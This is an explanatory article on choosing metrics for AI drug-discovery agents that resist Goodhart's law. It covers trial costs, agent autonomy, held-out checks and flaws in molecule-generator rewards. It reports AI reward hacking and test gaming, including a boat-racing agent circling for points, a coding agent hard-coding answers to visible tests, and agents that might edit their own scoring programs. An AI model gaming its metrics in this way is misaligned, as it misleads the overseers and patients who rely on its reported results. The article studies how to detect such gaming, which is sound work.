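# Choosing success metrics for AI-driven drug discovery that resist gaming

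## How drugs are developed and what AI agents do in the process

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It usually takes about ten years or more, and most candidate drugs fail. Companies have started to hand parts of this work to research agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of scientific work with limited human direction. By late 2026, such agents were designing molecules, analysing laboratory data and proposing drug candidates.

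A success metric is the quantity chosen to define success. People use success metrics to judge, train, fund or pay AI agents, research programmes and whole companies. Choosing one is harder in medicine than in software, because a programmer learns within minutes whether code runs, while a drug developer needs years of trials to learn whether a drug helps patients. Drug developers therefore rely on earlier, easier measurements, and a system that is good at improving those measurements can do so without helping any patients.

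### From target to payment

Drug development starts when researchers choose a target, usually a protein they believe drives the disease. They then search for a molecule that acts on the target, most often by binding to it. As Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D*, a drug must also reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, avoid affecting other proteins, be acceptably safe and, ultimately, work in people. During optimisation, chemists alter the molecule to bring it closer to meeting these requirements, and then it is tested in animals.

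Trials in people come in three phases. In Phase 1, doctors give rising doses to a small group, generally healthy volunteers, mainly to learn what is safe. In Phase 2, they test the drug in patients with the disease and see the first signs of whether it works. In Phase 3, they test it in larger groups of patients to confirm that it works. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug. Insurers and national health systems decide separately whether to pay for it, often by comparing it with treatments that patients already have, and how long they take varies by country.

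*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) used negotiated contracts for thousands of clinical trials to estimate 2000 to 2018 averages for the stages up to approval. It treats all the work before human trials as one "nonclinical" stage.

| Stage | Months until the next stage begins | Cash cost for one drug (2018 dollars) | Chance of moving on |
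|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical work | 31 | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 17 | $7.1 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21.0 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89.3 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 | $2.6 million | 88% |

The months add up to just under ten years. OpenAI, which counts from the discovery of the target, gives a total of roughly 10 to 15 years.

Multiplying the percentages shows where candidates fail. Of 100 that enter nonclinical work, 68 reach human trials, 41 reach Phase 2, 15 reach Phase 3 and eight or nine win approval. About 58 of the roughly 91 failures happen in human trials. The odds of approval depend heavily on the disease, at about 4 in 100 for cancer drugs and 18 in 100 for blood disorder drugs.

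Human trials also take most of the money spent on a successful drug before approval, $117 million of $132 million. Phase 3 costs the most because a typical drug needs three such trials, each with some 630 patients at about $53,000 per patient. But companies also pay for failures, including laboratory work on many candidates that are never tested in people. When Sertkaya and colleagues add the cost of failures, the average cost of a new drug (including studies after approval) rises from $173 million to $516 million, and the nonclinical share rises from 7% to 27%. Accounting for the cost of tying up capital for years brings the total to $879 million and the nonclinical share to 40%, while human trials still take about half. The nonclinical figures are the least certain in the study because they are based on a ratio from older research, not on contracts. Other estimates of the total range from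 $314 million to $4.46 billion. Deloitte's figure for 20 large companies in 2025 was $2.67 billion, according to *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026).

In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) pooled six decades of published data and found that 80% to 91% of drugs that passed earlier tests and entered Phase 1 never reached the market. They attributed 77% of failures to biology: the drug was unsafe, did not work or behaved badly in the body. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments, and they use the result to argue that animal tests predict human responses poorly. The failure rate itself is not in much doubt, since the percentages in the table imply 87%, which is within their range.

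So the largest gains would come from better odds in human trials. Shaywitz and his co-workers modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success across the whole process, and found that improving clinical success around Phase 2 helped most. Much AI work happens far earlier, in the search for molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful and results come quickly.

### What agents did by late 2026

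The big AI laboratories moved into biotechnology in 2026. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought the start-up Coefficient Bio in April for roughly $400 million and in June launched Claude Science, a research platform that connects databases, analysis tools and specialised agents. It also reports that OpenAI introduced a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in April and in October bought Orchestra Bio, whose agents monitor studies, track timelines and look for likely delays. Anthropic also set up its own biology laboratory (Reuters, *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026) and began drug programmes. In November Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion, according to Dogum in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*.

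Agents vary a good deal in how much they do alone. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the largest loop of action and feedback they can complete without a person stepping in. A level 1 agent assists or follows a fixed workflow. A level 2 agent revises its own designs in response to computed results, a level 3 agent revises them in response to physical experiments, and a level 4 agent sets the research agenda.

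*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a clear case of level 2, a 2026 Anthropic campaign in which two Claude models designed small proteins to bind 15 targets. In the main set-up, each model had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of processor time. Claude selected the site on each target, ran several specialised design models, optimised the results computationally over repeated rounds and picked the final candidates. People chose the targets, wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (a short book's worth of text), approved requests such as network access, fixed infrastructure problems and ordered the finished designs from two outside laboratories. The laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic adds that a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug-like molecule.

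Further along the process, agents and people were more entangled. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reported on partnerships with six organisations, and 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, went through the results:

- For the choice of target, the new company Pleiades used Claude to assess 45 pairings of a target with a disease.
- In the search for molecules, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs for Divergence Labs in a month, almost without supervision. Early screening turned up 20 that strip the allergy antibody IgE from immune cells, three of them better at it than the standard drug.
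- In optimisation, BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks.
- For manufacturing and regulatory files, Claude checked 1,061 pages for the company Enveda, found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more.
- In trial planning, Bristol Myers Squibb used Claude to analyse study plans and estimate their chance of success.

Halfway through the BigHat project, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and changed the measures they were using to evaluate molecules. That may well have been good science, but it also means an agent that helps design molecules helped decide how to score them.

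Mithril Medicine's animal testing shows how people and AI agents can divide the work. The company, which Anthropic bought in July 2026, had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. According to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), Tranbarger set the direction, made the plans and judged the results. Claude handled much of the coordination, data work and experiment planning, and 11 outside laboratories did the experiments. A treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy went from an idea to a first test in mice in under 18 months. Four of eight untreated mice died during the study, compared with one in the highest-dose group.

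People still made the decisions with the most serious consequences: which disease to work on, whether to advance a candidate, how to treat trial patients and whether to approve the drug.

### Four levels at which a metric acts

A metric can influence this work at four levels. The most mechanical is the training reward, a number that an algorithm adjusts a model to increase. For a model that generates molecules, the reward might be predicted binding strength. The algorithm uses the reward thousands or millions of times, without a person checking each result.

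The score for a single task measures the finished work. In the protein-design campaign, the score was the hit rate, the share of designs that bound in the laboratory.

Companies are judged on milestones, such as naming a candidate, treating a first trial patient or winning approval, and a great deal of money depends on reaching them. 钛媒体's *AI制药2026* puts upfront payments for the AI technology deals disclosed in the first half of 2026 at $1.8 billion, and the deals' total value at more than $50 billion if all possible milestone payments are included. Upfront payments were therefore less than 4% of the total.

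Finally there is the payment from a funder or health system: a grant, a tax credit, a price per patient.

How health systems pay for drugs can affect how AI agents are trained. If a health system pays about the same for any approved drug, whatever it adds to existing treatment, a company does best with the drugs that are easiest to get approved. Its managers ask for more candidates of that kind, its scientists give the agent a score that favours them, and the agent produces them. Even with a flawless training reward, the resulting drugs may be of little use to patients. The reverse also happens, when a health system pays for real benefit but a poorly designed computed score fills the pipeline with molecules that cannot provide any.

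### Proxies, Goodhart's law and gaming

Most of these metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the goal because the goal is slow, costly or hard to measure. Binding strength is one, and a comparison by Shaywitz shows its weakness: public databases list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, but there are only thousands of marketed drugs. A proxy's value depends on its predictive validity, which is how well it forecasts the outcome that people care about.

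A measure tends to lose that validity once it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. For example, if a company starts to rank its chemists by the number of compounds they make, the chemists have a reason to make easy variants of old compounds. The number may have tracked good work before the ranking, but it now does so less well.

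Selection alone can cause this, even if nobody cheats. Suppose that a design's predicted score equals its true quality plus a random error, and that both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of the top-scoring design's lead over the typical design is then error. Generating more designs raises the top score, but half of the lead is still error.

Specification gaming is when an AI system raises its score by satisfying the letter of a metric but not its purpose. For example, an agent told to deliver 30 binders and scored on hit rate could submit 30 near-copies of a published binder. The hit rate would be excellent, but the designs would have almost no scientific value. In its campaign, Anthropic partly guarded against this by requiring Claude to check that its designs were original.

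Reward hacking is specification gaming of the reward signal used to train a model or guide its search. In the standard example, OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing video game, where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It scored higher than human players without ever finishing the race.

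"Gaming" on its own is the general word, and covers people and firms as well as AI systems.

### The ten-year delay

The boat's designers could see what had gone wrong by watching the screen, but drug developers have no comparable check. Anthropic expects the Mithril treatment to be ready for human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Going from the start of Phase 1 to approval takes a little over seven years, based on averages from Sertkaya and colleagues. If trials start at the end of 2028, approval would therefore come in early 2036, about ten years after the mouse results. Some drugs win approval after Phase 2 alone, so a rare-disease drug could be quicker. Only about one in eight drugs that enter Phase 1 is eventually approved. Approval comes too late to serve as the reward in a training run, and by 2036 the model that did the work will be long obsolete.

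Faster development would shorten the wait but not remove it. *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*, in The Decoder, reports that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, expects AI to cut development from twelve years to seven or eight. Shaywitz points out that a trial must run long enough for the drug's effect on the disease to become clear, and computing power can't shorten that time.

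Every metric available before then is therefore a proxy, and the earliest are usually the least direct measures of benefit to patients. Computed scores take seconds and laboratory binding takes weeks. Phase 1 results take a year or more and mainly concern safety. This is one reason AI-discovered drugs could pass Phase 1 unusually often and then, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes, do no better than the historical average in Phase 2. Even a late trial may use a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, in place of how patients feel or how long they live. Approval comes later still, and no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by autumn 2026. Rentosertib, a lung-disease drug for which AI proposed the target and designed the molecule, entered Phase 3 that year, and 钛媒体 gives October 2029 as the trial's expected end.

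Shaywitz writes that "a proxy is not a shortcut simply because it can be measured sooner." Someone must first show that the early signal predicts the late outcome, which requires a record of both. If laboratories began using a score in 2026, they would not have the first sizeable batch of patient outcomes until the mid-2030s.

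## Stating the goal and testing a metric against it

Before choosing a metric, a company or funder needs to write down the goal as a quantity, even though nobody can measure that quantity in time to use it. They can then ask how an agent or a company might raise the proposed metric without getting closer to the goal.

### The goal

A reasonable goal for drug discovery is the health patients gain from a drug over the best treatment they already have, minus the harm the drug does. The gain counts only if the drug would not otherwise have appeared. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year of life by its quality.

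Suppose 10,000 patients a year take a new drug. Each gains 0.5 QALYs over the best existing treatment and loses 0.1 to extra side effects, so the drug adds 4,000 QALYs a year. If a rival would have launched an equivalent drug three years later, the developer's contribution is 12,000 QALYs, even if doctors prescribe the drug for decades.

The comparison with existing treatment is demanding because a new pill that lowers blood pressure exactly as well as an old one adds nothing, even if it easily beats a placebo. Scannell and Bosley (2016) point out in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that each drug that reaches the market lowers the value of undiscovered drugs without making them any harder to find. A developer can therefore keep finding drugs that work and still add less and less. The condition about drugs that would have appeared anyway may matter more as AI spreads, because companies that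 train similar models on the same public data could well arrive at similar molecules for the same familiar targets.

Harm includes injuries to trial volunteers, even when the drug they took never reaches the market.

This definition leaves open whose health counts, and whether a year of life for a patient today is worth more than one for a patient who can afford the drug only after its patent expires. It also ignores cost. A health system with a fixed budget has to give up other care to pay for a new drug, so an expensive drug can help the people who take it and still reduce health overall.

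Failed projects are the most awkward case. A well-run failure can show others that a target isn't worth pursuing. The goal as written doesn't count that as a benefit, so a company that followed it strictly would avoid risky but informative work. It would also neglect work on better laboratory and animal models of disease, and Scannell and Bosley suspect that a shortage of good models is the main constraint on the productivity of drug research. A funder that wants knowledge should probably pay for it from a separate budget, because any failed project can look like a success if "we learned something" counts towards the main goal.

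### Six questions to ask of a metric

Once the goal is written down, asking six questions reveals most of a proposed metric's weaknesses. The table applies them to the hit rate from Anthropic's protein-design campaign.

| Question | Answer for a hit rate |
|---|---|
| What is the cheapest way to raise it without serving the goal? | Pick easy targets, or submit near-copies of known binders |
| Who controls the measurement? | Outside laboratories measure binding, but the agent chooses which designs they receive |
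| How long is the delay? | Weeks for the metric, ten years or more for the goal |
| What does it leave out? | Safety, delivery to the right tissue, effect on the disease, comparison with existing drugs |
| How does the answer change with more search? | After enough rounds of testing, an agent could learn to make sticky proteins that bind to almost anything |
| What would reveal gaming? | A test against unrelated proteins, or in living cells, that the agent did not know about |

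The question of how to raise a metric most easily without advancing the goal needs a specific answer, preferably from someone who has tried to do it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a defect-finding AI system whose developers also scored how well its explanations matched the expected reasoning. One change to the system's prompt raised that score from 23% to 80% by making the system imitate the expected wording, but its defect reports were no more accurate than before.

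Control of the measurement matters because an agent that can choose what gets measured, or edit the program that measures it, can score highly without doing any chemistry. The delay determines how long such a fault can go undetected. A fault found within a week wastes at most a week's work, but one that only a Phase 3 trial can expose may affect every candidate a company has chosen in the meantime.

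The usual way to reveal gaming is a held-out check, a measurement of an agent's output that the agent could neither see nor optimise against. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) built one for coding agents, using 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests of each feature. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked in combination, which the written specification also required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the hidden pass rate was at most 21 percentage points below the visible one. On tasks needing more than 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

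### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a metric can break its link with the goal. The four ways often occur together but need different defences.

In the regressional form, selecting for a high metric also selects for luck. Suppose a company runs 20 small Phase 2 trials and takes the drug with the best result into Phase 3. That drug is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, so its Phase 3 result will usually be less impressive. Every imperfect metric has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because a statistician who knows how noisy the metric is can discount the top scores. The discount corrects expectations, but if all the trials are equally noisy, it doesn't change which drug ranks first.

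The extremal form appears when selection pushes candidates outside the range in which people observed the link between metric and goal. Sometimes the metric was only a simplification. For example, a program trained to predict toxicity from a few thousand ordinary drugs may be badly wrong about a molecule unlike any of them. In other cases the body behaves differently at the extreme. Lowering blood sugar helps people with diabetes until it drops so far that they faint. Scannell and Bosley use a term from physics, "domains of validity", for the range of conditions in which a model holds, and they want biomedical journals to make authors state it. *Embedded Agency* points out that the change in behaviour is sharp, which makes the extremal form harder to anticipate than random noise.

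Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a metric in a way that does not affect the goal. A patient's temperature usually falls as an infection clears, so temperature is a decent sign of recovery. Paracetamol lowers temperature but does not clear the infection, so doctors who judged infection drugs by temperature would wrongly conclude that paracetamol treats infections.

The adversarial form requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras to collect it. A drug company that pays its teams a bonus for every candidate they send into animal tests should expect them to send some weak ones. According to Scannell and Bosley, management targets for the quantity of research have sometimes been counterproductive.

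AI systems have only recently become capable of the adversarial form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimised against an imperfect score, and judged the models of the time too weak to manipulate it actively. By 2026 that was no longer true. When Zhao and colleagues asked AI agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, one agent produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

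*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this classification, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. Goodhart described a relationship that collapses under pressure, and random noise alone causes no collapse. Noise makes the top score too optimistic, but choosing the top scorer is still the best policy. The other forms can make further selection harmful.

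### A worked example

Suppose an agent generates candidate drugs and picks the one with the highest score. The score and the true value are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A candidate's expected true value is then half its score. The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.51 on average, so its expected true value is about 1.25. The best of 10,000 scores about 3.85, for an expected true value of about 1.93. Searching more candidates therefore finds better drugs on average, even with a score this imperfect.

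Now consider what happens if a flaw in the score gives one candidate in 1,000 a score of +6 when its true value is −1, worse than a typical candidate. An ordinary candidate scores above +6 about once in a billion, so an overscored candidate almost always ranks first when one is present. The chance that at least one is present among *n* candidates is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates searched | Expected true value of the winner, no flaw | Chance that a flawed candidate wins | Expected true value of the winner, with the flaw |
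|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 10% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 63% | −0.04 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

With the flaw, the expected true value peaks at around 80 candidates. At 1,000 the agent does about as well as random choice, and at 10,000 it does far worse. The winning score rises the whole time, so someone who watched only the score would think the search was going well.

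An ordinary validation study would probably miss the flaw. The flawed candidates lower the overall correlation only from 0.50 to 0.49, and a random sample of 200 candidates has about an 80% chance of containing none of them.

*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) makes a similar calculation for docking, in which a program fits molecules into a pocket on a protein and scores the fit. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 gets a falsely high score, high enough to rank above the molecules that really fit, and a laboratory can test only the top 100. A library of a million molecules contains ten of these false positives, which make up a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill the top 100 completely. These numbers are invented, but the result of a real screen of 1.3 billion molecules was much the same, and nearly all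 of the top 100 shared one chemical error.

Fixing the docking program in advance is difficult because its flaws are too rare to show up in the usual control tests and differ from one protein to the next.

### The assumptions behind the result

How well stricter selection works depends mostly on how large the metric's errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved results for two kinds of error in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. "Light-tailed" errors, such as normally distributed ones, are almost never enormous. If they are unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps finding better candidates indefinitely. "Heavy-tailed" errors are occasionally enormous. If their tails are much heavier than those of the true values, an extremely high score is almost certainly due to a huge error, and extreme selection ends up no better than picking at random.

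In the worked example, the outcome is worse than random because the flaw is correlated with low true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) found the same effect in a mathematical model where the largest errors tend to occur when true value is low. As selection became stricter, true value fell towards its minimum.

When a metric's errors are heavy-tailed, even an excellent correlation with the goal offers little protection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives rough limits for errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995, which few if any tests in drug discovery come near.

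The size of the flaw matters too. If the flawed candidates scored +3 instead of +6, they would win about 8% of searches over 100 candidates but almost none over 10,000, where the best ordinary candidate scores about 3.85. More search would fix the problem here. Testing a metric therefore requires estimating how the best flawed candidate's score compares with the best ordinary candidate's at the scale of search the agent will use, as well as checking whether the metric has flaws.

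The example also assumes that the agent picks a single winner and nobody checks it. Only about ten of the 10,000 candidates are flawed, so a laboratory that tested the top 30 would find about 20 ordinary ones, all with very high scores. Lyu and colleagues recommend something similar for docking. In their simulations, they took 20 molecules from each of five bands of the ranking, from the top 100 down to the top million. For the larger libraries, this cut the share of cheats among the tested molecules from 100% to 25–50%.

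They also suggest rescoring the top molecules with a different program, which may have different flaws. But the second program has to be good. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* found that newer AI models that predict how a protein and a molecule fit together struggled to re-rank docking results reliably.

### Why an agent's search is different

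A human team could tolerate the metric in the example. If a project made 100 compounds, it would go wrong about one time in ten, and the average result would fall only from 1.25 to 1.04. Chemists would also look at the top-scoring compound before spending money on it, and some of them would notice that it was odd.

An agent can search on a larger scale. If one design in 1,000 were flawed, the 35,000 antibodies that Claude designed for Divergence Labs would include about 35 flawed ones.

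The example probably understates the problem, because it treats candidates as random draws. An optimising agent takes the best scorers from one round and makes variants of them for the next. Once a flawed candidate appears, it gets the top score, and many of the next round's candidates inherit the flaw, so the rate of flawed candidates rises above one in 1,000. An agent that can read the scoring program may not even need to find the first flawed candidate by chance.

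The coding experiments support the same conclusion. When Zhao and colleagues gave their agents more steps, the gap between visible and hidden test results did not close, and in several set-ups the worst cases got worse. Poor engineering probably explains some of that gap, since a program can fail the hidden tests simply because its parts don't work together. But a drug developer who trusted the visible score would be misled whatever the cause.

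One possible remedy is to stop searching early. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed the method used in the example, which draws *n* candidates and keeps the top scorer. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, expected true value changes direction at most once as *n* grows. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold, which is about 80 candidates in the example.

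To find the threshold, their algorithm needs a set of candidates whose scores and true values are both known. Language-model developers can collect such a set fairly quickly, but drug developers would need patient outcomes. In practice, drug developers would have to substitute a slower but better laboratory test, which would have its own flaws.

### The case for imperfect metrics

A metric does not have to be near-perfect to be worth using. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them perfectly. Steady improvement is also one of the possible curves that Khalaf and colleagues describe. When everything is normally distributed and true value varies more than the error does, Majka and El-Mhamdi find a benign form of Goodhart's law. Among the very top scorers, the score becomes a weaker guide to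 which candidate is better, yet their average true value keeps rising. It is less clear how often these conditions hold in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two of the reward models that developers use to score the output of language models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. However, they warn that the errors are probably related to true value, which breaks one of the conditions for the reassuring result.

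Some of the best evidence for the optimists comes from docking itself. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared a screen of 1.7 billion molecules with an earlier one of 99 million against the same bacterial enzyme. The larger screen had twice the hit rate, and its best molecules were more potent. It also yielded fifty times as many inhibitors, but the researchers tested 1,521 molecules from it and only 44 from the smaller one. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports higher hit rates and potency from 2.6 billion molecules than from 7 million, although again only a few molecules, 34, were tested from the smaller library.

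These results are compatible with Lyu and colleagues' findings on cheating molecules. In their screens, these molecules were concentrated in a thin slice at the very top of the ranking and were almost absent beyond the first 100,000 places. A team that tests molecules from further down the ranking can benefit from a bigger library even though the library's top 100 molecules are worthless.

A metric can also be good enough because it correlates strongly with the goal. Scannell and Bosley modelled drug research much as the worked example does, with normally distributed scores and outcomes, and asked what share of the candidates that pass a test are truly good. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between score and outcome by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten, or sometimes a hundred, times as many candidates. With a weak correlation, extra screening achieves very little.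 In the worked example without the flaw, the best of 100 candidates at a correlation of 0.77 is as good as the best of 10,000 at 0.5.

Scannell and Bosley use this to explain why the cost of developing a drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while laboratory methods became vastly faster. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers often tried drugs on patients early. They tested few compounds, and their experiments were often poor by modern standards, but how some patients respond to a drug is an excellent guide to how others will. Later laboratories screened far more compounds with tests that were much worse at predicting patients' responses. Scannell and Bosley present this explanation as a hypothesis, and researchers can't return to the looser ethics of that period. Still, it suggests that developers should usually spend money on better tests before they spend it on screening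 more compounds.

Even a strong correlation does not protect against rare flaws. If the correlation in the worked example were 0.9, the best of 10,000 unflawed candidates would have an expected true value of about 3.5, and the flawed candidate would still score higher. A developer therefore needs separate evidence of how well the score predicts outcomes for ordinary candidates and of how many top scorers are confirmed by a better test. Published validation studies mostly provide the first kind. The second has to come from the agent's own output, at the scale of search the developer plans to use.

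## Computed scores for designed molecules

A molecule generator proposes chemical structures, and other programs usually compute a few numbers for each one. A formula combines these numbers into a single reward, which training tries to increase.

Chemists also use these scores to rank molecules already on a list. A 2026 review, *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, says a score's flaws do fairly limited harm when people use it only for ranking, but are more dangerous when a generator optimises molecules for it.

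### One published reward, term by term

Yadunandan and Ghosh (2025), in *ReACT-Drug*, describe a typical system. Given a target protein, it looks up similar proteins, breaks the molecules known to bind them into fragments and picks one fragment at random. The generator then makes 15 changes to the fragment, choosing each from a library of small edits found in real compounds. The reward is:

*R* = 1 × binding + 0.1 × drug-likeness − 0.1 × difficulty of synthesis + 0.35 × novelty

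The published formula doesn't specify whether the terms are rescaled before they are added. If they are added on their usual scales, with the sign of the binding score reversed, the average results for six target proteins contribute as follows.

| Term | Usual scale | Average result | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | About 5 to 12 | 9.7 | +9.7 |
| Drug-likeness | 0 to 1 | 0.31 | +0.03 |
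| Difficulty of synthesis | 1 to 10 | 3.15 | −0.32 |
| Novelty | 0 to 1 | 1.0 | +0.35 |

The binding score comes from AutoDock Vina, a docking program. For each position of the molecule, Vina adds up estimated contributions from close contacts, hydrogen bonds and contact between greasy surfaces. The score is an energy in kilocalories per mole. A more negative score means stronger binding, and a difference of 1.4 means roughly a tenfold difference in strength. Vina normally treats the protein as rigid and handles water crudely, so errors of 2 kilocalories per mole, or about thirtyfold in binding strength, are common. The score also doesn't measure whether binding would change what the protein does.

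Making a molecule bigger is often the easiest way to improve its docking score, because each added atom can make more contacts. The ReACT-Drug designs averaged 487 daltons. A common guideline for oral drugs sets the limit at 500, and the averages for two of the six targets were slightly above it.

For AKT1, a protein involved in cancer, the designs averaged −9.13, while known inhibitors averaged −8.39 with the same program. The difference could mean that the designs bind better than the known inhibitors, or only that the generator found features that Vina overvalues. Yadunandan and Ghosh report no laboratory tests that could distinguish between these explanations. They also compare their best design for a dopamine receptor, at −10.7, with known inhibitors at −7.75, but that comparison means little because the second figure comes from a different docking program with its own scale.

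Drug-likeness here means QED, the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness. It compares eight molecular properties, such as weight, greasiness and number of aromatic rings, with their usual values in approved oral drugs. QED doesn't account for the target, so a generator can get a high score with small, simple molecules that don't bind to it.

ReACT-Drug had the opposite problem. Its designs had an average QED of 0.31, lower than the 0.34 average for compounds that chemists had rejected as too complex in the 2012 paper that introduced QED. Yadunandan and Ghosh call their values moderate and attribute them to a trade-off with binding, but the weights in the reward probably explain much of the result. On the usual scales, raising QED from 0.31 to its maximum of 1 would add 0.07 to the reward. Improving the docking score by 0.07 kilocalories, far less than docking's error, would add the same amount.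 Even if the binding term were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it would count ten times as much as drug-likeness. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the search agent AlphaEvolve, warns that an optimiser may ignore a requirement if the penalty for breaking it is small. It recommends a much larger penalty and an instruction that any solution that breaks the requirement is invalid.

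The synthesis score estimates how hard a molecule is to make, based on how common its fragments are among known compounds, with penalties for complications such as very large rings. Because the score doesn't plan a synthesis, a generator can lower it by joining common fragments in ways that no practical reaction allows. A more direct approach is to reward designs for which a program can plan a particular route. In *Synthesizability via reward engineering* (2026), such a reward produced an average of 727 designs per run that matched a chosen two-reaction route, compared with an average of one without the reward. However, the 727 designs shared only about 22 core structures, and a planned route can still fail in the laboratory.

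Novelty depends on which molecules the designs are compared with. Yadunandan and Ghosh report 100% novelty against MOSES, a standard benchmark set that contains only molecules between 250 and 350 daltons. The designs' average weight is outside that range, so any molecule of that weight would count as novel, even an exact copy of a marketed drug.

### Validity, uniqueness and novelty

Papers on molecule generators nearly always report three percentages. Validity is the share of outputs that obey the basic rules of chemical bonding, uniqueness is the share that aren't duplicates, and novelty is the share that don't appear in a reference set. These scores help catch a broken generator, but a useless generator can still score perfectly on all three.

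Validity often follows from the design of the software. ReACT-Drug can make only chemically valid edits, so its 100% validity was guaranteed. Li and colleagues make the same point about SELFIES, a notation in which every string of symbols represents a valid molecule. A molecule that is valid in this sense can still decompose in air.

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), Renz and colleagues showed that a trivial program could produce molecules that were almost all valid, unique and novel. The program took known molecules and inserted one carbon atom at a random place in each. Its outputs also looked realistic because they were nearly copies of real compounds.

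Some generators get the same percentages with molecules that bear little resemblance to real ones. *Molecular generation by Fast Assembly of (Deep)SMILES fragments* lists a search-based generator, Graph MCTS, with 100% validity, 100% uniqueness and 99.4% novelty, but a score of 0.015 on a separate 0-to-1 measure of resemblance to real molecules. A program that only drew molecules from the training set scored 0.929 on resemblance and zero on novelty. Ryabchenko (2025) reports that most generators do well on the popular benchmarks but often fail to produce compounds that a medicinal chemist would find plausible.

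### A disputed early experiment

Renz and colleagues also tested whether generators exploit the programs that score their molecules. They took public data on three proteins, with 667 to 842 molecules for each, including 40 to 140 active ones. They split each data set in half, then trained two activity predictors on the first half, which differed only in their random starting point, and a third on the second half. Three kinds of generator then optimised molecules against the first predictor, while the other two served as controls.

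The optimised score rose, but the two control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. All three should have risen together if the generators had been finding active molecules, so Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one predictor or its training data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result but disputed the explanation. They set aside a tenth of each data set, added close variants of those molecules and scored them all, and found that the predictors disagreed even without a generator. For the molecules that the first predictor rated highest, the gap between it and the control trained on the other half of the data was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one protein, molecules that the first predictor scored between 0.5 and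 0.6 got less than 0.2 from that control. A generator that found ordinary molecules with high scores would therefore have produced much the same gap. When Langevin and colleagues built tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start, the failure did not appear.

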